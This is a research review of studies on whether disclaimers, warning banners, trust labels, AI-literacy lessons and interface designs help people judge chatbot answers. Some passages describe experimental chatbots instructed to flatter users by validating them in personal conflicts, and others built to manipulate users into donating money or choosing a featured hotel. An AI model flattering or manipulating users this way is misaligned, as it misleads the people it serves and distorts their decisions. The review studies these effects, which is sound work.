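Many chatbots display a line such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether a fuller warning about health advice works better. They recruited 500 US adults through Prolific and assigned 116 to see only that line. The other 384 first read cards that each named a risk, showed an example conversation and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. Some read about risks of chatbots in general and others about risks in health. Some also read why the risks arise, such as that a chatbot generates text by probability and often can't trace its sources. Everyone then saw the same five conversations, on diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating.

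Average trust was 3.13 on a five-point scale among people who saw only the standard line and 2.73 among those who read the cards. The difference is 0.45 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen person who read the cards would trust chatbots less than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 62% of the time. Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones did. Explaining how the risks arise made no reliable further difference.

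The researchers had also expected the cards to make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot for health. Confidence averaged 3.85 among those who read the cards and 3.97 among those who did not, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Participants' comments suggest why the cards did not raise confidence. Many wrote that they should check important information, but few wrote what they would check or how, and one concluded that AI "can not be trusted".

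The effects depended on how much people knew about AI, which Zhou and colleagues measured with two test questions. Among people who saw only the standard line, those who knew least trusted chatbots most and were most confident about when to use them. The cards lowered this group's trust the most, bringing it closer to that of people who knew more. Only the more knowledgeable participants became more confident in their decisions, while people who don't enjoy effortful thinking became less confident.

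Zhou and colleagues see the narrower gap as a correction of misplaced trust. That is plausible, but it depends on the knowledgeable participants having trusted chatbots about the right amount, which nobody measured. The five replies came unedited from ChatGPT, and the researchers did not compare participants' trust with the replies' medical accuracy. If the replies were accurate, the cards may have led some people whose trust was well placed to trust them too little. The experiment also can't show whether "AI can make mistakes" has any effect, because it had no group without a warning.

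One result suggests that the cards did more than lower people's opinion of AI in general. They made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot over ordinary web search for medical questions and for help with living with a condition, but had no detectable effect on that preference for companionship or advice on healthy living. If chatbots are worse than search at the first two tasks, people became more discerning about when to use them. But Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether they are worse, and a chatbot can also harm someone who turns to it for company.

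*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) measured how much people relied on right and wrong advice. The researchers asked 400 people to answer two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from a chatbot and then answered again. The researchers chose the advice at random, so about half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

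One group received advice ending with a reminder that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". For another group, the researchers highlighted words the chatbot was uncertain about. A third group received an argument for an answer but had to work out which answer it supported. The table covers only logic questions where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

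| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% |
| Advice with a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| Advice with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Advice that only implied the answer | 58% | 37% |

People who saw highlighting or implied answers followed less advice, both right and wrong, like the stricter user in the earlier example. People who saw the reminder followed less wrong advice but no less right advice, which greater strictness can't explain. Perhaps the reminder prompted them to reread the question. Rereading would help with a logic puzzle, which anyone can solve by thinking harder, but it wouldn't help anyone count beans hidden in the middle of a jar. On the jar task, the reminder did not reliably improve people's ability to tell right advice from wrong.

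This is the best evidence that a general disclaimer can improve judgement, but it is weak because it comes from only two questions and about 100 people in each group. Bo and colleagues made twelve comparisons of the ratio of right to wrong advice followed, across the tasks and interventions, and only this one was statistically significant at the usual level (p = 0.04). Chance could easily produce one such result in twelve. People who saw the reminder also did not score significantly better on the questions than people who didn't.

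Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, makes the opposite claim, that disclaimers can create overconfidence because people take them as a sign of honesty. The claim rests on a survey of 52 people, mostly highly educated, who gave 378 ratings of short passages about finance, medicine and AI. Some passages had no disclaimer, which provides the control that Zhou and colleagues lacked. But Todkar used it mainly to compare how much people felt the disclaimer had influenced them. That question can't measure much, because people who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the most influential version, which was in bold type.

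The paper does not compare trust in passages with and without a disclaimer, and Todkar did not measure overconfidence. The evidence for the "trap" comes from written comments, including one from a respondent who felt the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. Some people clearly react this way, but the survey can't show how many or whether they make worse decisions.

### Warnings about a flattering chatbot

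A chatbot can also mislead people by agreeing with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no warning. The other three had a banner above the chat throughout:

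- "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- A notice that the chatbot is AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The same notice, with a further sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

The first banner, the kind of notice that recent legislative proposals have focused on, had no detectable effect on any measure. The two stronger banners lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. People who saw them also thought the chatbot less objective and were less likely to want to use it again. But the banners did not reliably make people less sure that they had been in the right, or more willing to apologise or make amends.

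In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the two stronger warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09. The drop in trust is probably not due to chance, though the drop in belief could be. The researchers conclude that the warnings changed how people saw the chatbot without reducing its influence, but the effects are similar in size, so the contrast is less sharp than that conclusion suggests.

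The researchers also decided in advance to treat an effect as negligible only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations or more. For belief in being right, they could not rule out improvements of 0.19 and 0.20. For willingness to make amends, they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 with the first and the strongest banners, but not with the middle one. The warnings may therefore have reduced the chatbot's influence a little, but a large reduction is very unlikely.

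Even a large reduction would not have shown better judgement. Some participants were presumably in the right, and the chatbot was correct to agree with them. A useful warning would make only the people who were wrong doubt themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues couldn't test for this because they had no independent assessment of who was right in each conflict.

The researchers suggest that people may accept that flattery works on others but not that it works on them. The chatbot's influence may also come from making people feel understood, and the warnings did not reduce that feeling. They think changing the chatbot itself would help, for example by having it ask questions before taking the user's side.

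### Explaining what confuses an AI

A more specific message describes the conditions in which a system goes wrong. In their study of the AI that classifies skin lesions, Ventura and colleagues gave participants one of five introductions, then asked them to rate 15 of the AI's outputs. The first group saw no examples, the second saw examples in which the AI was confident, the third saw examples in which it was unconfident, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's output even though the lesion was the same.

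Only this last introduction reliably changed trust compared with seeing no examples, and only when people rated individual outputs. It did not reliably change their answers to a questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole. Unexpectedly, people who learned about the weakness trusted individual outputs more, rating their trust at about 73 out of 100 on average, compared with 67 among those who saw no examples. Their estimates of the AI's accuracy were also about six points higher.

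Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between these ratings and the AI's actual performance, which they defined in six ways. The two groups differed reliably in this distance under three of the definitions for trust and four for estimated accuracy. The researchers consider this partial support for their prediction that disclosing limitations would produce the best-calibrated trust.

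But the measure can't show discrimination, because someone who gave every output the same rating could still score perfectly.

The researchers also found that the gap between trust and performance depended more on the cases people saw than on the introduction they read. They had divided the cases into five sets, and the set accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap, while the introductions added about 3%. They infer that participants noticed how well the AI was doing.

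However, some of that 31% may result from how distance is calculated. If everyone gave every output a trust rating of 70, people whose set was 70% accurate would have a distance of 0, and people whose set was 50% accurate would have a distance of 20. The set would then explain all the variation in distance, even though nobody had noticed how accurate their set was. The sets accounted for only about 6% of the variation in trust ratings, which is a better measure of how much people responded to what they saw.

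Ventura and colleagues found no sign that people's trust moved closer to the AI's performance as they worked through the 15 cases, though an attempt to model this directly failed to give reliable estimates. The participants had little to learn from, because nobody told them which outputs were right. The students who talked to Jones and colleagues' misleading chatbot had the same difficulty when they never learned the correct answers.

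### Trust labels and certificates

Unlike a standard disclaimer, a label can distinguish between products, because a certifier can give it to one and refuse it to another. It could help people choose a good medical chatbot even if it didn't help them spot that chatbot's wrong answers. In Liao and Sundar's terms, a certificate from an established review board is an expensive cue, but it will be useful only if the board turns down bad products.

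Researchers have mostly asked whether labels raise trust, and their results conflict. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which AI labels raised users' trust and another, by Wischnewski and colleagues, that found no evidence of this. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), on automated investment services, also reviews conflicting results. In one 2008 study, labels had no effect on trust, possibly because participants didn't know what the labels meant. In other research, seals for online shops raised trust and eased people's concerns.

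One proposed explanation is a "trust tipping point", which the two papers describe differently. According to *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, a label can raise trust in a system up to a certain level of trustworthiness but adds nothing beyond it. *Bridging the Communication Gap* states that labels work best on moderately trustworthy systems and less well on very good and very bad ones.

If a label raised trust only in weak products, lax certification would worsen calibration. Suppose people's trust is 0.5 in a weak product and 0.8 in a strong one. If both carried the label, trust might become 0.65 and 0.8, and people would see less difference between the two than before. A strict certifier would prevent this by refusing to label the weak product, but its label would not raise trust in the strong one either. The label would help mainly if people learned to be wary of products without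 it.

A label might also make people less careful. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which certification raised people's trust in a system before they had used it and made them less vigilant. Checking less is reasonable if the product is good at the task at hand, but even a properly certified chatbot gives some wrong answers.

In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024), 478 people read guidelines that described AI in cars as either "trustworthy" or "reliable". Those who read "trustworthy" saw the technology as more benevolent and easier to use, but the two groups' judgements of three specific scenarios did not differ significantly. The word "trustworthy" seems to have created an impression of goodwill without any evidence of it.

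These findings don't show whether labels help people choose good products. To find out, researchers could offer people a mixture of good and bad products, have a strict certifier label some, and compare how often people who see the labels and people who don't pick a good one.

### Promotional messages

Favourable examples of AI raised trust in the Morning Consult poll, which had no reported comparison group. Experiments with comparison groups suggest that reassuring messages often have little effect. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes an online experiment in Belgium in which Kleizen and colleagues gave people general information about ethical AI in government projects. The information made little difference to people's trust or their support for the projects. Their existing trust in government and AI, and their worries about privacy, were better predictors of both.

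Li and Aral tested text that Google uses to explain its AI search. The text covers the pros and cons and describes how drawing on high-quality web results reduces false answers. On average it had no effect on trust, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI. The researchers did not compare trust with the accuracy of the answers, so they can't show whether these people's trust came to match accuracy better or worse. The same text accompanied every answer, so it could not have helped anyone tell which answers were wrong.

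Half the passages in Todkar's survey contained a cruder kind of promotion, with phrases such as "experts recommend", "millions of people" or "don't wait". Average trust was 3.90 out of 5 with these phrases and 3.97 without them. Todkar suggests that educated respondents recognised the phrases as sales language. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

### Messages about a particular answer

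A message can help people tell right answers from wrong ones if it differs between the two. In Steyvers and colleagues' simulation, people were better at judging answers when the chatbot's wording matched its own confidence. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Unlike a standard disclaimer, a contradiction is evidence about the particular answer it comes with.

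But people can also treat a specific cue as a general warning. Bo and colleagues tested highlighting that was specific to each answer, and participants still followed less of both the right and the wrong advice. One reason may be that the highlighting marked words the chatbot had predicted with low confidence. A chatbot may have low confidence in the choice between "large" and "big" but high confidence in the fact itself, and participants did not know how the researchers had chosen the words.

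Li and Aral also found that highlighting passages by the AI's confidence lowered trust. Some participants saw only uncertain passages marked, in orange. Others also saw confident passages marked in green, and their trust fell by less. Li and Aral summarise this as people trusting answers less whether the AI's confidence is high or low. Their experiment doesn't quite show that, because nobody saw an answer marked only in green, so the orange passages may account for the whole fall.

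### When lower trust is still useful

A warning can prevent harm without making anyone better at spotting errors. If a chatbot's wrong answer about two medicines could kill someone, and ignoring a right answer costs only a call to a pharmacist, it makes sense to reject more answers of both kinds. Suppose a warning reduces the share of right answers that people accept by r and the share of wrong answers they accept by w, and the AI is right with probability p. The warning does more good than harm if

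cost of accepting a wrong answer ÷ cost of rejecting a right one > (p × r) ÷ ((1 − p) × w)

In Bo and colleagues' experiment, highlighting reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 18 percentage points and of right advice by 14, although the fall for right advice was not statistically significant. On these figures, if the AI is right half the time, the warning is worthwhile even if accepting a wrong answer is no more harmful than rejecting a right one. If the AI is right 95% of the time, accepting a wrong answer has to be about 15 times as harmful as rejecting a right one for the warning to be worthwhile. At 99%, it has to be 77 times as harmful.

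Questions about medicines may well meet even the last of these conditions, but questions about films don't meet the second. The argument therefore supports strong warnings for dangerous uses better than one warning for all uses, and it weakens as AI improves.

Whether a warning helps also depends on what people do after they reject an answer. Someone who rings a pharmacist is probably safer. The cards that Zhou and colleagues tested moved people towards web search for medical questions, and the researchers note that the results range from the US medicines regulator to Reddit posts. A person who gives up a fairly accurate chatbot for a stranger's post may be worse off.

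For harms that have little to do with whether an answer is right, lower trust may be enough. People who read Zhou and colleagues' cards became less willing to give a chatbot their contact details and the specifics of their health problems. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, the stronger banners made people slightly less likely to want to return to the flattering chatbot. If they acted on that, it would have fewer chances to mislead them, even if each conversation was just as persuasive. However, the researchers asked only about intentions.

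All these experiments measured people's reactions during or soon after a single session. A regular user may see the same disclaimer under a chatbot's answers thousands of times. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time, the disclaimer will usually appear under a correct answer, and people may come to ignore it as they would an oversensitive alarm. Bo and colleagues suggest showing a disclaimer only where errors are especially common. People might then keep noticing it, and it would give them a reason to doubt that answer more than others.

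## Whether education and practice teach people when to rely on AI

Most warnings make people stricter with every answer, right or wrong. A lesson allows more time to explain where AI fails, and people on both sides of the argument about trust recommend AI education. The Tony Blair Institute expects training to help more people adopt AI. Researchers who favour calibrated trust hope it will help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Measuring how willing people are to use AI after a lesson tests only the institute's expectation.

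### Whether people who know more want to use AI more

Most people share the institute's expectation. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) asked four groups whether people who know more about AI want to use it more, and 64% to 74% of each group said yes. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurer said they would aim AI products at the customers who knew most about AI. But when the researchers compared 27 countries and ran six studies of individuals, they found that people who know less about AI usually want to use it more.

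The studies of individuals measured people's knowledge with tests instead of asking how much they thought they knew. In one study, 234 undergraduates answered 25 questions about AI, then rated how much they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (handing in its text unchanged). Each extra correct answer went with a rating 0.05 points lower, so students ten answers apart differed by about half a point. In another study, people who scored higher reported using AI tools less over the previous six months.

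According to the researchers, AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it works, and their awe makes them want to use it. Their enthusiasm doesn't come from thinking AI is more capable. In a study of 1,000 people, those who knew less about AI thought it was less capable and feared it more, but were still more interested in using it.

The pattern reversed for some tasks. In the last study, some people considered tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece, while others considered tasks that don't, such as checking facts for a news outlet. People who knew more about AI had a weaker preference for using it on the first kind of task, and a stronger preference on the second, than people who knew less. Knowledgeable people may therefore be more selective. But Tully and colleagues did not measure how well AI performs these tasks, so the study can't show whether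 being more selective led to better choices.

Tully and colleagues warn that educating the public may make AI less appealing. Their evidence is indirect, because they measured what people already knew rather than teaching them. The OECD survey found that people who said they could explain AI were more confident in the government's use of it, so feeling knowledgeable may have a different effect from scoring well on a test. Still, Tully and colleagues' results make education a doubtful way to raise adoption, especially for chatbots that write or converse like people. A company that wanted only more users might do better to advertise AI as magical. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) notes that this could lead customers to overestimate what AI can do.

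### What short lessons change

A short lesson made some Estonian students more suspicious of ChatGPT without making them better judges of it. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly divided 36 students in their last year of school into two groups. One group spent about four minutes reading a text that explained how ChatGPT generates answers, showed examples of its mistakes and gave tips for using it. The other group read only a general introduction, which took about one minute.

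Each student then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, four of them wrong. They could use ChatGPT's answer or choose another from a list.

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a longer and more active lesson on French pupils aged 13 to 15. In a two-hour workshop, 76 pupils learned why chatbots make mistakes, then practised writing prompts, judging the replies and asking again. Two days later, they and 40 pupils who had not attended used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

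| What students accepted | Taught | Not taught |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's wrong answers (Puppart and Aru) | 49% | 56% |
| ChatGPT's right answers (Puppart and Aru) | 63% | 81% |
| Incomplete prompts (Clerc and colleagues) | 52% | 67% |
| Complete prompts (Clerc and colleagues) | 74% | 79% |

In Estonia, the small fall in accepted wrong answers could be due to chance, but the larger fall in accepted right answers was statistically significant. Across both groups, students rejected a wrong answer from ChatGPT 69 times but found the right one in only 22 of those cases. At that rate, a student who had read the full text would solve about 3.2 of the eight puzzles, compared with 3.8 for one who had not. The design exaggerates this difference, because students who rejected a right answer couldn't go back to it. With only 36 students, Puppart and Aru could also have missed a moderate benefit.

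The French results are more encouraging. The workshop led pupils to accept fewer incomplete prompts without reliably reducing how many complete ones they accepted, although a direct test of whether they had become better at telling the two apart was inconclusive. The clearest change came after pupils had accepted an incomplete prompt, when those who had attended the workshop asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Workshop pupils' judgements of the chatbot's replies also depended more on whether the prompt had been complete. They scored 11.4 out of 20 on the science problems, against 10.3 for the others.

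Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the classes may already have differed in scientific ability. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. Even so, unlike the Estonian text, the workshop gave pupils something useful to do with a doubtful reply. What pupils said about AI changed little, and their questionnaire answers did not predict how well they used the chatbot. An education campaign that measured its success with a questionnaire could therefore miss a real improvement or report one that hadn't happened.

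*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a game called LLMimic, in which people play a language model in training. They guess the next word, imitate sample answers and choose the reply that a scoring system prefers. The researchers randomly assigned 274 US adults to play the game or watch a video about the history of AI. On a self-rated AI literacy scale, players averaged 55.2 and viewers 51.4.

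Trust fell in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 out of 7 among players and from 4.91 to 4.54 among viewers. The drops were too similar to attribute to the game. Both lessons discussed AI's limits, which may explain the drops. But every group had a lesson, so the researchers couldn't rule out that people gave lower ratings just because they were answering a second time.

Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to extract money without giving a cause, or steered them towards a featured hotel. The odds that the chatbot succeeded were 42% lower among players, so a chatbot that persuaded half of the viewers would persuade about 37% of the players. Players also resisted the charity request, so their resistance looks more like general caution than an ability to spot manipulation. Among people who paid, players gave more than viewers to the charity and less to the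 chatbot with no cause. This hints at discernment, but the comparison leaves out everyone who refused.

A lesson can also change which questions people intend to ask. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues showed Australian adults without a university education an animation or a set of images about health questions. Both made people less willing to ask ChatGPT riskier health questions, but no less willing to ask lower-risk ones. Calibration researchers want this kind of selective caution, although the trial measured intentions and not what people later asked.

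Urging people to be sceptical seems to work less well. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with advice from an AI that became less accurate over time. Calls for scepticism did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

### Whether literacy "recalibrates" trust

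In *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (September 2026), Pierre Haritz, Hendrik Krone and Thomas Liebig claim that AI literacy recalibrates trust instead of increasing it. They rely mainly on a 2022 experiment by Chiang and Yin. By their account, people who had taken lessons relied on a machine-learning model when it performed well and held back when its output was uncertain or flawed.

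The newer experiments support the claim that lessons don't generally raise trust, but they give much weaker support to the claim that lessons bring trust closer to reliability. The French workshop and the Australian trial offer some support for the second claim, while the Estonian students, if they changed at all, became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Puppart and Aru themselves cite an earlier experiment in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of error, so the length of the lesson can't fully explain the difference.

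Haritz and his co-authors would teach in more depth. In their example, pupils sort cards showing animals, draw the rules they used as a decision tree, and write those rules as a program. A pupil who has done this might see an AI's mistake as the result of particular data or rules, and so neither ignore the mistake nor reject the whole system. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether their approach improves trust. Few schools teach this way. In a review the paper cites, pupils used a model without changing it or working through its steps in 69 of 89 classroom activities about one common type of machine learning.

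They also report that people with moderate knowledge of AI seem best at matching their trust to its reliability, while very experienced users may rely on it too much. If so, a campaign couldn't assume that more familiarity always helps.

### How well skilled users judge themselves

People who know a lot about AI may overrate how well they do with it. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, asked 246 US adults to answer 20 logic questions from the law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT on each one. Participants got 13.0 right on average but thought they had got 16.5. They also thought ChatGPT alone would have got 17.7, when it got 13.7, so much of their confidence in themselves may have been confidence in the chatbot.

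People who rated their technical knowledge of AI more highly overestimated their scores by more. The correlation was only 0.21, so self-rated knowledge accounted for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. The link may also arise because people who overrate their knowledge tend to overrate their scores too. Self-rated technical knowledge had no reliable link to how well people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones.

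In the researchers' second study, of 452 people, those with ChatGPT overestimated their scores by 3.8 questions and those without it by 3.9, so ChatGPT wasn't needed to produce the overestimation. Both groups overestimated even though the researchers offered them a small payment for accurate estimates. ChatGPT raised people's scores by 3.6 questions and their estimates by about the same amount. The size of the error also depends on the model. If a newer chatbot got 19 of the 20 questions right and people copied its answers, an estimate of 17 would be too low.

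*Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) gives some evidence in the other direction. Students who depended more on AI tended to feel more capable, but this link was slightly weaker among those with higher AI literacy. The difference explained less than 1% of the variation in how capable students felt.

Knowing the subject seems to help a little. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared how tutors and people recruited online made decisions about tutoring. When the AI suggested a wrong answer without an explanation, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the others 75.5%.

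Caring about accuracy is not enough either. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment with an AI model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. People working alone got 27% right, and people with the AI got 9%. Paying people for accuracy raised the score with the AI to 16%, which recovered less than half of the loss.

### Whether people learn from ordinary use

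Regular users get plenty of practice, but they seldom find out which answers were wrong. Even when they do, many say it doesn't change their trust. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) asked people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, how chatbots' false statements had affected their trust. About half (49%) reported no change, 20% a minor fall and 31% a significant one.

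The researchers conclude that people adjust their trust to the context. Only 11% described doing so consciously, for instance by trusting a chatbot less when a decision mattered more. Some people whose trust didn't change had been sceptical from the start, so they hadn't necessarily failed to learn. The survey relied on people's own accounts, so it can't show whether anyone's trust matched a chatbot's accuracy.

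Experience with AI can also strengthen a mistaken belief. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate how much time AI saves on simple tasks, and that using it makes the error worse. Nor does help from AI necessarily teach people good judgement. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged doubtful claims better while an AI helped them, but their accuracy without its help fell over four weeks. Fatigue within each session may explain part of that decline.

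People in everyday settings sometimes rely on AI too little. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students using ChatGPT for quizzes, found that they ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly in 14.6% of cases, and followed an incorrect suggestion in about 4%. The second figure may be low because ChatGPT gave few wrong suggestions. Even so, a lesson that made these students more suspicious of ChatGPT could have led them to lose more right answers than they gained.

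People learn more from practice when they see the right answers afterward. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students learned to discount a misleading chatbot only if they saw the right answer after each conversation. Some products could provide this feedback. For example, a navigation app could show how often its predicted arrival times had been right, because it can detect when the driver arrives. A chatbot that advises a tenant on a dispute usually couldn't do the same, because it rarely has a record of how the dispute ended.

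### Help while people are using AI

Designers can also help people at the moment they decide whether to accept an answer. In 2020, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy tested displays of an AI's confidence. Participants used census data to guess whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from a model's predictions. When they could see the model's confidence in each prediction, they relied on it more where its confidence was high. They did not become more accurate overall, because they would have needed knowledge the model lacked to correct its low-confidence predictions.

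A year later, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways of making people think before they accept advice. They asked 199 people to choose ingredient swaps that would make meals healthier. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But they rated the most effective designs lowest, and the benefit was greater for those who enjoy effortful thinking.

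Later experiments show that deciding first protects people only partly. In the studies by Jones and colleagues and by Bo and colleagues, all participants answered alone before they received advice, but many still gave up correct answers or adopted wrong ones. The studies had no group that saw the advice first, so they can't show how much answering alone first helped.

More time to think doesn't guarantee better choices either. In Puppart and Aru's experiment, students who spent longer on ChatGPT's wrong answers rejected more of them, but those who spent longer on its right answers also rejected more of them. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites research on exercises that make people's confidence in themselves more accurate, such as treating a decision as a bet. The exercises helped people rely on AI more appropriately but were not enough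 on their own.

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that explanations alone do not reduce over-reliance on AI. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations help only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. For example, a user can check a chatbot's sum if it shows each step, but a fluent paragraph defending the total may only make the answer more convincing.

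*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, from November 2026, tested an interface that combined an explanation with separate advice for each type of data. This richer interface led people to follow the AI more often without making them more discerning. Across the experiment, people overrode the AI in 30.5% of cases, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. If the AI is usually right, a design that prompts more overrides can easily do harm.

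Whether the extra effort is worthwhile also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose answering first takes 30 seconds and lets people catch a third of the AI's wrong answers, without causing them to reject any right ones. Over 100 questions, this takes 50 minutes. If the AI is right half the time, people avoid about 17 errors and spend three minutes for each one avoided. If it is right 95% of the time, they avoid fewer than two and spend half an hour for each.

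There is also less evidence that these designs work on tasks without a right answer. *Framing an AI with Values* points out that people who use AI to write want to work without interruption, while most attempts to reduce over-reliance have had people choose between correct and incorrect options. Someone drafting a letter may have no answer to give before seeing the AI's suggestion.

### What a public campaign could use

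Only a chatbot's maker can have it show confidence beside each answer, delay a reply or require users to answer the question themselves first. A campaign could recommend answering first as a habit, but people would have to remember to do it each time and accept the extra work.

But it could offer practice with feedback. An online exercise might show people ten chatbot answers, ask which they would accept, and then reveal which were right and how to check the others. This would combine the practice that French pupils had with the feedback that helped Jones and colleagues' students. The organisers would need to include enough right answers that people couldn't score well by rejecting everything, and update the examples as chatbots improved.

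A campaign could also tell people how well particular products perform. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a benchmark score of 85% means little to an everyday user, and suggests that literacy programmes publish simple summaries of what to expect. One might read, "This chatbot answered 19 of 20 questions about voting deadlines correctly in October."

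AI makers have less reason to add steps that users dislike, even if those steps prevent mistakes. Large buyers could insist on such steps. A school, for example, could teach pupils to question a chatbot's replies and also buy one that asks for their answer before giving its own.

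## Whether candour about limits costs trust or adoption

A notice that a chatbot answered 19 of 20 questions about voting deadlines correctly also tells people that it got one wrong. Many communicators fear that admissions like this drive people away. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019), scientists and policymakers often assume that admitting uncertainty makes them look incompetent and lowers trust. The review contrasts this with Onora O'Neill's view that such openness might build trust.

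The fear that candour costs trust or adoption treats trust in the speaker, trust in the product and uptake (whether people use the product or follow the advice) as one thing. Candour can raise one of these while lowering another. Suppose the maker of the imaginary plant app admits that the app missed 5 of 100 poisonous plants. A walker might think the company more honest and trust the app less, but still download it because she would miss 40 on her own. Her lower trust in the app is bad for the company's marketing, but it may be closer to the app's actual reliability.

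### Stating uncertainty about a figure

The largest body of evidence concerns statistics in the news. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one text, some participants read only that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The table gives the pooled effects across the four experiments, in standard deviations, compared with giving the figure alone.

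| How the text expressed uncertainty | Trust in the figure | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A sentence saying it could be higher or lower | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The range did not detectably reduce trust in the source. The vague sentence reduced trust more, especially trust in the figure itself. An effect of −0.55 means that, about 65 times in 100, a randomly chosen person who read the sentence would trust the figure less than a randomly chosen person who didn't.

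The researchers then tested a range on the BBC News website by questioning 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment. Readers who saw the range thought the figure less certain but trusted it and the statisticians about as much as other readers did. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. In their study, a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but had no effect on trust in the source.

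Some loss of trust in an uncertain figure is reasonable, but readers responded more to the existence of uncertainty than to its size. In one of the 2020 experiments, the size of the uncertainty had no reliable effect on how uncertain people thought the figure was, even though the widest range was four times as wide as the narrowest. If an AI company published a margin of error, its customers might not be able to tell a small margin from a large one. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't make people see the figure as uncertain, so a writer can disclose uncertainty without readers noticing it.

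People also disagree in ways the averages don't show. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites research in which 25% to 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

Admitting that evidence is weak is more serious than admitting that a statistic is imprecise, and it reduces trust more. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, people who read that the evidence for wearing eye protection against COVID-19 was of low quality trusted the information less, and were less willing to wear eye protection, than people who read that it was of high quality. Communicators fear this reaction, but it is also how a sensible reader should respond to weak evidence.

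### Balanced and persuasive messages

Kerr and colleagues' 2022 experiments tested fuller candour, using texts that followed the five rules for informing people. In April 2021, 1,959 unvaccinated British adults under 50 read either a persuasive or a balanced text about COVID-19 vaccines. They rated the balanced text's trustworthiness at 5.39 out of 7 and the persuasive one's at 5.28, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The two groups were about equally willing to have the vaccine.

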